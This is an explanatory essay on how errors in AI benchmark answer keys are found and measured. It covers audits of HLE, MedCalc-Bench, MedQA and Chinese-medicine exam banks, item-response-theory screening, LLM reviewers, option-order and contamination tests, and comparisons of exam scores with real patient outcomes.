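Neither estimate is very precise. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that the organisers' 15.4% comes from audits of 200 questions at a time, which students from leading American universities tried to solve in full. With samples that small, chance alone could move the result by about five points either way. The preprint instead describes samples of 300 questions, audited by expert reviewers. No whole number of questions out of 200 or 300 comes to 15.4%, so the organisers probably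 adjusted the result.

FutureHouse's 3.7-point margin of error is surprisingly narrow, because a simple random sample would need about 580 questions to achieve it and HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry combined, including those with images. FutureHouse may have read more than half of the questions and allowed for that in its calculation. If it read fewer, the true margin is wider, and the difference between 29% and 25% could easily be due to sampling error.

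Both sides have an interest in the answer. FutureHouse publishes its own benchmarks, and its agents rely on the literature, so they lose marks on a test whose keys contradict it. The organisers would prefer a low figure. That the two groups came within four points of each other when they counted objections in roughly the same way is therefore reassuring. The organisers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update as people report problems, and FutureHouse has released 149 of HLE's questions as a vetted subset.

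### What HLE-Verified changed

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) audited the whole bank, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The procedure doesn't support the conclusion that the other 73% of HLE is wrong.

Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models then attempted each question up to eight times, which helped to identify questions where the models persistently disagreed with the answer key. In-house experts then decided whether to accept each question. They required positive evidence that both the wording and the answer were sound, so a question could fail without anyone finding a fault in it.

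Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable, and models proposed repairs too. Each team fixed the wording first, then the solution and then the answer, without changing what the question tested. In-house experts then chose among the proposals or combined them, and moved any question that was still doubtful to the uncertain group. One repaired question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The experts changed it to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

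Many of the revised questions already had the right answer. The team also corrected worked solutions, which don't affect a model's score. Its results give a rough estimate of how many revisions could affect scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the text-only questions overall, and 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. The other questions stayed the same, so the changed ones should make up about 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. This share isn't quite an error rate, because some changes only repaired garbled notation.

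The number of uncertain questions, 689, depends partly on what the auditors were able to judge. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they marked as uncertain most of the answers they hadn't accepted. They tried to repair questions only in subjects where they thought experts could settle the answer objectively. Across all 1,832 questions that they didn't accept unchanged, they judged about half of the recorded answers valid. Counting the 668 questions they accepted, they considered roughly 63% of HLE's answers valid and the rest either wrong or too hard to verify.

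Most models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised bank, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The larger gain was partly inevitable, because the auditors rechecked questions partly on the basis of disagreement between the models and the answer key. The models were therefore bound to have low original scores on the questions the auditors changed.

The repaired questions were also fairly easy. Grok 4.1, the weakest of the models, got 43% of them right and, judging from its scores, only about 24% of the rest. HLE's original filter could explain this, since a question with a wrong key gets past it however easy the question is. But models also helped with the repairs, and the same pattern would appear if the new keys followed the models' answers. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to give the repaired questions to experts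 who haven't seen the new keys or the models' answers.

The order of the models didn't change, with Gemini 3 Pro still first and Grok 4.1 still last, because the wrong answer keys had lowered every model's score by a similar amount. HLE's errors therefore matter less for ranking models than for measuring how many of these questions a model can answer.

Outside experts did much of the checking and repair, but all of the paper's authors work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, which are among those compared. The authors could have gained by changing answer keys to suit their own models, but the results show little sign of this. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, compared with 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 9.95 for GPT-5.2. However, the table gives this Qwen model exactly the same original scores as Claude Opus 4.5, which may be a copying error, and the text puts its gain at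 8.92 points rather than 8.2.

### Scores calculated from patients' notes

Questions based on clinical notes have an extra source of error, because extracting the facts needed for the answer can introduce mistakes. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can use a patient's notes to calculate one of 55 medical scores or values, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract facts from the notes and scripts to calculate the answers.

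Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-checked the 1,047 test questions. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each answer five times from the notes, without seeing the recorded one, and generally kept a result if at least four attempts agreed. This gave them 887 new answers. Of these, 220 differed from the recorded answer by more than 5%, and in another 66 Gemini found that the question couldn't be answered from the notes. These 286 disputed answers make up 27% of the test.

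Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers, one physician per answer. They worked from the notes and the question, without seeing the recorded answer or Gemini's. Their results agreed with the recorded answer in 10 cases and with Gemini's in 37.

If the physicians were right, the recorded answers were wrong in 80% of these cases. The team had picked the largest disagreements, so the 80% doesn't apply to the test as a whole. If it applied to all 286 disputed answers, about 229 of the recorded answers, or 22% of the test, would be wrong. The true number could be lower, since smaller disagreements may be less serious, or higher, since the team set aside 160 questions on which Gemini's attempts didn't agree closely enough.

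The mistakes show why reading the questions isn't enough. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently taken a hemoglobin result for albumin, a different blood measurement. In another, a script counted one part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice. A reviewer who saw only the question and a plausible number would probably miss both. A third question asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. An expert could catch that mistake by reading the notes.

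Before recalculating the answers, the team had asked Gemini to inspect the recorded ones, and it flagged 26.6% of them. This is close to the 27% from recalculation, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two different models, because Gemini did both checks and may have misread the same scoring rule twice. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their repeated attempts share this weakness.

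Wrong answers in a bank can also harm models trained on it. The team trained two copies of a small Qwen model, one on the original answers and one on the recalculated ones. On the 50 questions that the physicians had answered, the copy trained on the recalculated answers averaged about 52% late in training, and the other about 38%.

The physicians could settle most of these disputes because a medical score has a published formula. An auditor of LingLanMedBench's TCM case records would have no such formula for diagnosing the pattern. Practitioners disagree about patterns so often that an auditor's diagnosis differing from the answer key would be weak evidence that the key is wrong.

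### Questions that examiners had already checked

Exam questions usually have clearer answers, and researchers have audited copies of them for years. The Google team behind the Med-Gemini models had American primary care physicians re-examine the 1,273 test questions in MedQA, a bank in the style of the American medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports that at least three physicians assessed each question and saw the recorded answer only in a second step. They looked for missing figures, wrong answer keys and questions with more than one possible answer. Google had an interest in finding faults because it wanted to measure its own model's performance more accurately, though removing a faulty question would help its rivals' models too.

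In another early audit, MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues re-annotated questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge bank that models had nearly mastered before HLE came out. Zhai and colleagues cite it as evidence that errors in a large bank can change how models rank, although their own corrections to HLE didn't change the rankings.

Problems in medical banks are still easy to find. In *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), medical students removed a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The recorded answer was the ninth, but the correct answer is the fifth. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician read samples from four medical banks and found questions with missing images, units or options. One question in the MedMCQA bank asks for the correct blade angle in a dental procedure but lists only "A", "B", "C" and "D" as options.

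Exam questions can lose diagrams or numbers when they are copied into a dataset, and an October 2026 audit of Taiwanese exam questions suggests that this can look like a problem with the answer keys. The audit, reported in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), used software to compare the official keys of repeated questions and flagged 27 of 31,312 groups of duplicates as having conflicting keys. A manual check found that 14 of the 27 involved figures missing from the extracted text, so questions with the same wording had different answers because their pictures had been different. Another 9 differed only in spacing or punctuation, 2 had other innocent explanations, and 2 were real conflicts.

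These examiners very rarely contradicted themselves, but an exam board that reuses a question can also reuse a wrong answer key, and comparing the two printings wouldn't reveal the error. For a bank such as TCMQA, which software extracted largely from PDFs, an auditor should probably start by comparing items with the original papers. People with little knowledge of medicine can do this, leaving the practitioners free to check the answers.

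### Auditors make mistakes too

Auditors are also experts reading questions, and their later judgment isn't necessarily better than the original reviewers'. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) gave clinicians 319 MedQA questions, chosen so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly according to the key. When the clinicians also disagreed with the key, it was unclear whether the question was simply hard, the key was wrong, or the clinicians, who had trained in Britain, were following different standards from the American exam.

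Auditors' findings may also depend on what they are told in advance. Before the clinicians reviewed the last 170 questions, the team told them that the model did rather poorly on this set. One clinician agreed with the model less often on these questions than on the earlier ones. The questions may have differed, but an auditor who expects a bank to be full of errors could well find more of them.

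A single expert's verdict is hard to check. In the MedCalc-Bench study, only one physician reviewed each case, and the physicians disagreed with Gemini's new answer in 13 of the 50 cases. They were probably right in most of the 13, but the exact number is unknown without a second physician's review.

Results from audits that examine only suspicious questions are easy to misquote. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (September 2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks by flagging questions on which at least half of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, then having a language model check them against authoritative sources. The recorded answer was wrong for 23.8% of the checked questions and right for 65.4%. The 23.8% figure shows how well the flagging worked, and the team warns that it is not the benchmarks' error rate.

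Auditors may choose whole banks in a similar way. FutureHouse looked into HLE because its questions seemed puzzling. A team that picks a bank at random and finds almost nothing wrong has less to publish, so banks in published audits probably have a higher average error rate than other banks.

HLE's rate is an especially poor guide to TCM-3CEval, which takes its items from textbook exercises and doesn't filter them by whether models fail. Someone making a harder version might add such a filter. DeepSeek appears to have missed 91 of the 447 questions on which the team scored it. If only 9 keys in the whole set (2%) were wrong and DeepSeek missed all 9 of those items, a harder version made up of the 91 missed questions would have wrong keys on about 10% of its items.

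## Checks made with statistics and with language models

Auditors who read a whole bank spend most of their time on items with nothing wrong. They can use the answers models have already given to choose which items to check, because a model that knows the subject should do better on an item than one that doesn't. If strong models keep missing an item that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. Exam boards traditionally try out new questions on examinees for a similar reason, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026).

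### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory is a set of formulas for the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, applied a common version to 71 language models answering medical questions. It uses three numbers:

- **Ability** (*θ*) describes the model, on a scale where the average is 0 and most models fall between −2 and 2.
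- **Difficulty** (*b*) describes the item. It is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.
- **Discrimination** (*a*) also describes the item. It is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

The formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

If an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, a model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%, for a model with ability 2, 18% for one with ability 0, and 5% for one with ability −1. If the discrimination were only 0.3, the same four models' chances would range from 35% to 57%, and the item would be of little use for telling which was stronger. If the discrimination were negative, stronger models would do worse on the item.

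A model that knows nothing can still guess, so testers often add a floor *c*, which is 0.2 for an item with five options:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The chances in the example then become 24%, 35%, 60% and 85%.

A program estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties and discriminations by searching for the values that make the table of right and wrong answers most probable. A model's estimated ability is therefore roughly how often it matches the key on the rest of the bank. This works well as long as most of the keys are right.

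### One wrong key and forty models

In the repaired wind-cold item, the patient isn't sweating and the right answer is A, Mahuang Tang. In this hypothetical example, software has mistakenly marked B as correct. Forty models answer the item, ten at each of four ability levels, and the last column shows how many chose B.

| Ability | Expected if B were right (difficulty 1) | Expected if every model guessed | Expected if B is wrong | Chose B |
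|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

B can't be the right answer to an item of ordinary difficulty, because eight or nine of the strongest models should then have chosen it. But B could still be right if the item is so hard that every model guessed. The results are about eight times as likely if the key is wrong as if every model guessed, so they are useful evidence that the key is wrong but don't prove it.

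The options the models chose are more informative. Suppose the ten strongest models all picked A, but the key gives a different answer. Ten models guessing at random would all choose the same unkeyed option less than once in a million times, so guessing is not a serious explanation. Either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake. Their answers can't show which, so somebody has to check the question against the *Shanghan Lun*.

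### Two audits that started from models' answers

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) turned this comparison into a score. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item, one on which a very strong model always matches the key and one on which it never does. The score is how much better the second curve fits. They used the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Among the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had a wrong answer recorded in the key, leaving aside items with no single best answer.

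GPT-5.4 made most of those judgements, after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. Land and Bikel also read the highest-scoring items themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors but sometimes judged a key correct when the item had no single best answer. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel. Removing it barely changed the ranking of items, but the remaining models may share its biases.

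The 95% applies mostly to a different kind of test from a TCM exam. Four of the seven benchmarks ask which of several responses to a request is better, and they account for 842 of the 874 flagged items. The other 32 come from GPQA Diamond and two banks of maths questions. Many of the errors in the first four come from a rule used to build one benchmark, which marks a very short response as better than a detailed one with a planted flaw. For a question about how to make escargot, the "better" response summarises the recipe in one sentence and the "worse" one gives it in full.

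Still, some of the errors could easily occur in a TCM bank. One question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150, but the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options. The error came from an older bank. In another case, a team converting a calculus problem to multiple choice changed the answer from 209.1 metres to 198.7, and a later benchmark copied the wrong key.

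The method also flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions. Land and Bikel couldn't check these, so they assumed the keys were right and counted all six as false alarms. On such questions, weak models guess and strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer, as GPQA's writers intended. But some of the six may contain errors, given the estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond is invalid.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used a simpler signal, the correlations between items. If all the items in a bank measure one ability, models that get one item right should tend to get the others right too. The team calculated these correlations for nine benchmarks, flagged the 50 most anomalous items in each, and had people with relevant knowledge check the results.

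Two licensed medical professionals read the flagged items from MedQA and two medical parts of MMLU. A native Thai speaker read those from a set of Thai exams, a psychologist who specialises in maths assessment read the maths questions, and one of the creators of a safety benchmark read its items. For general subjects such as chemistry and econometrics, the team relied on public references such as Wikipedia. In the best case, reviewers confirmed 42 of 50 flags (84%).

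The answer key to one MedQA question gave an artery as the first place a thyroid cancer would spread, but the reviewers favoured the lymph nodes of the neck. In a Thai question, scanning software had apparently misread the numeral seven as three, leaving no correct option. Another Thai question asked what a doctor should do if the national anthem starts playing just as an emergency patient needs help. The keyed answer was to run back by a route where nobody would see. The reviewer thought running straight back was at least as defensible, and attributed the key to the examiners' emphasis on outward conformity. Statistics can flag an item like this, but explaining it requires knowledge of the culture.

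The confirmed flags include wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and scoring errors. On one maths question, the scoring software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The reviewers knew they were reading suspicious items, which may have made them quicker to find fault.

Both methods need a fairly large panel of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. In Land and Bikel's tests, precision among the top 100 flagged items was 98% with the full panel, 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With 15 models, counting how many of the ten strongest models missed each item worked about as well as the formulas, so a small team could do this check in a spreadsheet.

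### Good items that a screen throws away

Deleting flagged items without reading them can remove most of the questions on a topic. Luo and colleagues started with 100 questions on each of 11 medical topics and kept only those on which success correlated with success on the rest of the topic. This left 645 of the 1,100 questions, including only 31 of the 100 on communication skills.

Removing 41% of the questions only slightly improved predictions of how models would answer unseen questions, from 81.2% correct to 83.3%. Many of the discarded questions may have been sound. Knowing how to break bad news has little to do with knowing how to ask about alcohol, so good questions on the two needn't correlate.

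TCM has the same problem. In TCM-5CEval, Grok 4 came first on non-drug therapies such as acupuncture but only tied for sixth on the classics. If a bank is mostly about herbs and classical texts, a model that is good at acupuncture may look weak overall, and sound acupuncture items may be flagged as faulty. A team can reduce the risk by analysing each topic separately and by using the flags only to choose which items experts should review.

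### Language models as reviewers

Models can also read the items themselves. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, describe BenchGuard, a system that gives a model all the materials defining a task and asks it to find faults. They tried it on 50 bioinformatics tasks. Experts had already revised 17 of these, and Tu, Wang and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues.

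| Who found the issue | Issues matched, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 |
| At least three of the five models | 11 |
| At least one of the five models | 20 |

The whole audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes, but people then had to sort the five models' 383 findings. The team went through the 272 findings that matched no expert revision in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each, which seems quick for bioinformatics. They concluded that five tasks had probable faults missing from the experts' revisions. In one task, all five models reported that the reference program dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, which the experts hadn't recorded.

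The paper describes the experts' revisions as independent of BenchGuard, although four of the paper's six authors are affiliated with Phylo, the company that published the revisions.

These results apply only partly to knowledge questions. In 21 of the 24 issues, the instructions left something out, such as which statistical method to use. A model can find such a gap by comparing the instructions with the reference program, which must use a specific method. A TCM item has no program, only a question, some options and the letter of the keyed answer. To check that answer, the reviewing model has to know what the *Shanghan Lun* prescribes. Only one of the 24 issues was a plain factual error, a gene listed as coding for a protein when it doesn't. BenchGuard is therefore good evidence that models notice missing information, such as whether a patient is sweating, but hardly any evidence that they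 notice wrong facts.

Truong and colleagues' test of a model reviewer has a similar limit. They asked OpenAI's o1 to review 100 school maths questions. Their percentages imply that 30 questions were faulty, 28 because of scoring errors, one because of ambiguity and only one because of a wrong key. They report that o1 identified the invalid questions with 98% precision. With only 30 faulty questions, however, wrongly flagging even one valid question would lower precision to 97% or less, so the 98% may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 judged correctly.

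*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests medical reviewing more directly and reports worse results. It pairs correct clinical texts with copies that contain an error. A model succeeds on a pair only if it approves the correct text and flags the faulty one, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The vast majority of the models scored below 25%. They tended to flag too much or too little, and the same model could err in opposite directions in different languages. A team that wants a model to review a Chinese bank should first test it on Chinese items with known answers, half of them given deliberately wrong keys.

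When a human or model reviewer finds that a case lacks essential information, the team can keep the case and change the recorded answer to "not available", as suggested by Ye and colleagues, who audited MedCalc-Bench. A case record that never mentions sweating could then test whether a model responds that it lacks the information to choose between Mahuang Tang and Guizhi Tang.

### Moving the options around

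Experts can't tell from reading an item whether a model's answer depends on the order of the options. Huang and colleagues tested for this dependence in TCM-5CEval's single-choice questions. They rotated the five options so that each appeared once in every position, and gave a model credit only if it chose the right option all five times. They set the models to give their most probable answer each time, to keep random variation out of the results.

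| Model | Questions | Ordinary accuracy | Right in all five orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Core knowledge | 92.0% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Non-drug therapies | 78.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | Classics | 49.2% | 29.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Classics | 33.1% | 8.4% |

No model's score could have risen, because passing in all five orders includes passing in the original one. The size of each drop therefore matters more than the fact that every score fell, which Huang and colleagues stress.

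The "ordinary" scores are probably averages over the five orders, although the paper describes them as accuracy on the original questions. DeepSeek-R1's score of 78.7% is impossible with 166 questions, since 130 right answers would give 78.3% and 131 would give 78.9%. It does fit 653 right answers out of the 830 that the model gave across all five orders. The scores for Gemini and GPT-4o are also impossible with 166 questions but fit 830 answers.

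If so, DeepSeek-R1 got 78 questions right in every order and was right about 60% of the time on the other 88. A model with the same average accuracy, 78.7%, would have been right in every order on only 30% of the questions (0.787⁵) if it were equally likely to be right on each question and its answers in different orders were unrelated. If its answers never changed with the order, that figure would have been 78.7%. DeepSeek-R1's figure was 47%, so it seems to answer many questions correctly whatever the order and many others inconsistently.

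Huang and colleagues attribute the wavering to a lack of deep, stable understanding, and they may often be right. But a model may also waver because two options are defensible. On the faulty wind-cold item, for example, a model could reasonably choose Mahuang Tang or Guizhi Tang, whichever came first. If several strong models waver between the same two options, a practitioner should probably read the item.

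### Has the model seen the exercises?

TCM-5CEval's textbook exercises are published, so models' training data may well include some of them, with answers. Experts can't tell whether models were trained on the exercises by confirming that the answers are right.

*From Small to Large* tests for contamination by showing a model only the options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Another model then judges whether the reconstruction matches. On 2,576 questions from three medical banks, the strongest models reconstructed about one in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, which suggests that most of their scores didn't come from memory. This evidence is limited because a model may have seen a question and still fail to reconstruct it.

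A model may also succeed without having seen the question. Any TCM student given the five formulas in the wind-cold item could guess that the question describes a patient with a cold and asks for a formula. The test would be more informative for a long case, because a model could hardly guess details such as the patient's age and occupation.

When the same study gave models the questions without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of the fall is probably unfair to the models, because a "which of the following" question may have many good answers without the list. Even so, a multiple-choice score seems a poor guide to how a model would answer a patient, because patients don't supply five options.

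Wrong answer keys can also help show whether a model has already seen a benchmark's answers, because it would otherwise have little reason to agree with them. Land and Bikel flagged some preference questions as probably mislabelled. On these questions, the scoring model Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the recorded answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its makers tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which.

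This test needs adapting for a bank based on textbooks, because a model trained on the textbook will repeat the book's mistakes even if it was never trained on the exercises. Errors made while building the bank, such as an answer letter attached to the wrong question, are more revealing because no textbook contains them. If an audit finds 20 such keys, random guessing would match about four of them, and a model that usually answers correctly would match fewer. A model that matched 15 would almost certainly have been trained on the bank.

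Contamination also weakens the statistical search for wrong keys, because miskeyed items look sound if the strongest models have memorised the recorded answers.

### When five models miss the same question

To find common weaknesses, Huang and colleagues collected the single-choice and multiple-choice items that at least five of their 15 models missed. Among the single-choice errors, 69 concerned pattern differentiation, the largest group, and another 48 concerned classical case studies. The team concluded that models have a significant deficit in pattern differentiation. They don't mention checking the answer keys for these items first.

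A threshold of five is low, because the other ten models may have answered the item correctly. If 15 models each missed 30% of the items at random, 48% of sound items would make the list. Real models tend to miss the same items, so the true share is probably lower. For open-ended questions, the team took the quarter with the lowest average scores, so the list is the same length however good the questions or the models are.

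A list of the items that at least five models missed would include nearly every miskeyed item, but most of the items on it would be sound. TCM-5CEval has 1,705 single-choice and multiple-choice items. Suppose 35 of them, or about 2%, are miskeyed, and the list includes all 35 along with 30% of the sound items. It then has 536 items, of which 6.5% are miskeyed. If the team looks only at items that 13 or more models missed, and this leaves 30 miskeyed items and 50 sound ones, a practitioner could find 30 of the 35 errors by reading 80 items, less than 5% of the bank.

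Practitioners often disagree about patterns, the subject of the largest group of items, which is another reason to check them. The problem may be smaller here than in the studies of practitioners, because textbook cases are tidier than real patients. But a high error rate on these items could result from either poor reasoning by the models or answer keys that are too narrow.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the answer keys before analysing its results. It tested models on statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions, then took the questions that at most one model had answered correctly and compared them with the original exam materials. Two keys were wrong, both in the same high school exam. The other questions checked this way were hard, needed an image or referred to another question. HLE-Verified used disagreement between models and the key in a similar way.

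### Costs and blind spots

| Check | Cost | Errors it catches best | Errors it misses | Dependence on the models under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Minutes of skilled time per item | Unclear wording, outdated or disputed answers | Slips that reviewers skim over, mistakes they share | None |
| Statistics on models' answers | Very little, once the answers exist | Wrong keys, conversion errors | Mistakes that the models share | High |
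| Models as reviewers | About 29 cents per task for five models in BenchGuard | Missing information, contradictions between documents | Wrong facts that the models believe | High if the same models are reviewing |
| Option-order test | Five runs instead of one | Unstable answers, possibly items with two good options | Most wrong keys | Complete, since it tests the model |
| Contamination tests | One or more extra runs | Questions the model has memorised | Exposure that leaves no clear trace | Complete, since they test the model |

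At BenchGuard's price, five models could review the 450 items of TCM-3CEval for about $130 and all 38,279 items of TCMQA for about $11,000. The actual cost should be lower, because BenchGuard's price is for bioinformatics tasks and these are short exam questions. Two expert answers per TCMQA item would cost $1.9 million at GPQA's rates. Practitioners would still need to sort the models' findings, but this would take far less of their time than answering every item.

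None of these automated checks would normally reveal a missing topic, any more than experts' ratings of individual items would.

Relying on the models under test to check the question bank can also distort the scores. If a team deletes every item that the strongest models miss, those models' scores rise, and the bank loses the questions that reveal their shared misconceptions. The same could happen if a team lets those models rewrite the answer keys. A person should check each change against a source, and the team should report scores from before and after the changes.

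The hardest errors to find are those that reviewers and models have learned from the same book. In the earlier example of 450 items, two reviewers who trusted the same textbook left about 26 wrong keys, 22 or 23 of which came from the book. If the strongest models also learned from that book, they match the wrong keys that came from it and the weaker models don't, so the formulas rate those items as excellent. A statistical check that catches 80% of the other errors still leaves about 23 wrong keys. A model that has learned the correct answers from a better source loses a point on each of them, so it looks slightly less able.

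Adding more models with the same training doesn't help, but giving a model a different text to work from might. With TCM-5CEval, for example, a team could show a model each item from the older textbooks' exercises with the relevant page of the newer book, and ask whether the answer key matches the page. The model would then compare two documents, as in BenchGuard, and wouldn't have to rely on what it learned in training. A practitioner would still have to decide which book was right, but only for items where the key and the page differed.

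## Comparison with patient records and real use

A question bank can have a correct answer key for every item and still be a poor guide to how a model handles patients. Checking this requires criterion evidence, which comes from comparing models' test scores with their results on the work the test is meant to represent.

Expert opinion can't replace comparison with patient records and real use. Huang and colleagues had experts validate TCM-5CEval for "clinical relevance", which is a judgement about the questions. A practitioner can truthfully say that the choice between Mahuang Tang and Guizhi Tang comes up every winter, but a model that answers a multiple-choice question about it correctly may still do badly with a real patient who hasn't mentioned whether they are sweating.

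Evidence from real patients is fairly scarce. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* cites a review that found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

### Ten hospital notes for each question

In March 2025, Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA, a bank of American licensing-style questions, with records from a large academic medical center. They classed the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and converted it to a standard code. Then they searched the records for ten progress notes in which a physician had written that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". This paired each question with ten patients whose care, in principle, required the same knowledge.

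Their main measure is

α = P(correct on a real case | correct on the matching question)

To calculate it, they kept only the questions a model had answered correctly and took its accuracy on the matching cases. They say α would approach 1 if the test had perfect criterion validity. These are four of the seven models in their results:

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | α | Cases whose question the model missed |
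|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other three if every question has the same number of cases. For PMY MedLlama, the value is (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45) / 0.25, or 0.09.

Alaa and colleagues point out that α is only slightly higher than a model's overall accuracy on hospital cases, and conclude that a right answer on MedQA doesn't strongly predict success with similar patients. This understates the link, because overall accuracy includes the cases that α is based on. Comparing α with the last column is fairer. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of the cases whose question it had answered correctly, and only 9% of the others. The gap is more than 25 points for four of the seven models, but only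 about three points for GPT-4.

An α of 1 is also a strict requirement. Even if hospital notes are harder than exam questions for every model, the exam could still predict which model will do best on the notes.

Across the seven models, MedQA scores had almost no correlation with accuracy on hospital cases (about −0.06). Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score but the highest accuracy on hospital cases. This is discouraging, but the evidence is weak, because with only seven models even a correlation of 0.7 could be due to chance.

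The experiment has other weaknesses, some of which the team acknowledges. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and the team doesn't report how often. If it left 40% of the cases unanswered and the team counted those as wrong, its accuracy on the rest was 47%, about level with Llama 3. The team also writes that GPT-4 ranks first on MedQA, but their table shows PMY MedLlama ahead, at 0.75 to 0.71. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also far behind the models available in late 2026.

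The most serious problem is that questions are matched to patient notes by a shared answer. A physician's plan may list metformin, for example, because a patient who came in with pneumonia already takes it for diabetes, while the exam question was about choosing metformin for a new patient. Alaa and colleagues accept that a shared answer may not be the best measure of similarity, and suggest that clinicians help define a better one.

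The team also compared the content of the questions and the notes. They used software to extract the medical concepts from both, and sorted each question and note into one of 15 kinds of clinical task, such as diagnosis or managing treatment. MedQA covered a range of tasks but had too many diagnostic questions relative to treatment ones. The notes contained far more concepts per patient, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand. Exam writers remove such details on purpose, so candidates don't have to work out which facts matter. The questions also list possible answers, and every model's accuracy on MedQA fell as the number of options rose.

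### When the public asks the questions

Physicians write hospital notes, but patients who consult a chatbot describe their own symptoms, and a large randomised trial suggests that this changes the results a great deal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

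The answer keys were good by the standards of most benchmarks. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios before, listed the relevant conditions.

The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but participants using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. These participants were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions and no better at choosing what to do.

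In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. They often missed it because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions they received. The models sometimes gave inconsistent advice as well. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

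The trial is directly relevant to exam questions because Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA items about the same conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Noise may explain some of the missing correlation, but not a drop from 95% to about a third. The ten scenarios averaged about 24 items each, and a score on 24 items can easily be 15 points off by chance.

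The team also tried a more lifelike test, in which language models played the patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants and varied much less. Their results only weakly predicted what people would choose to do, and did not predict which conditions people would name.

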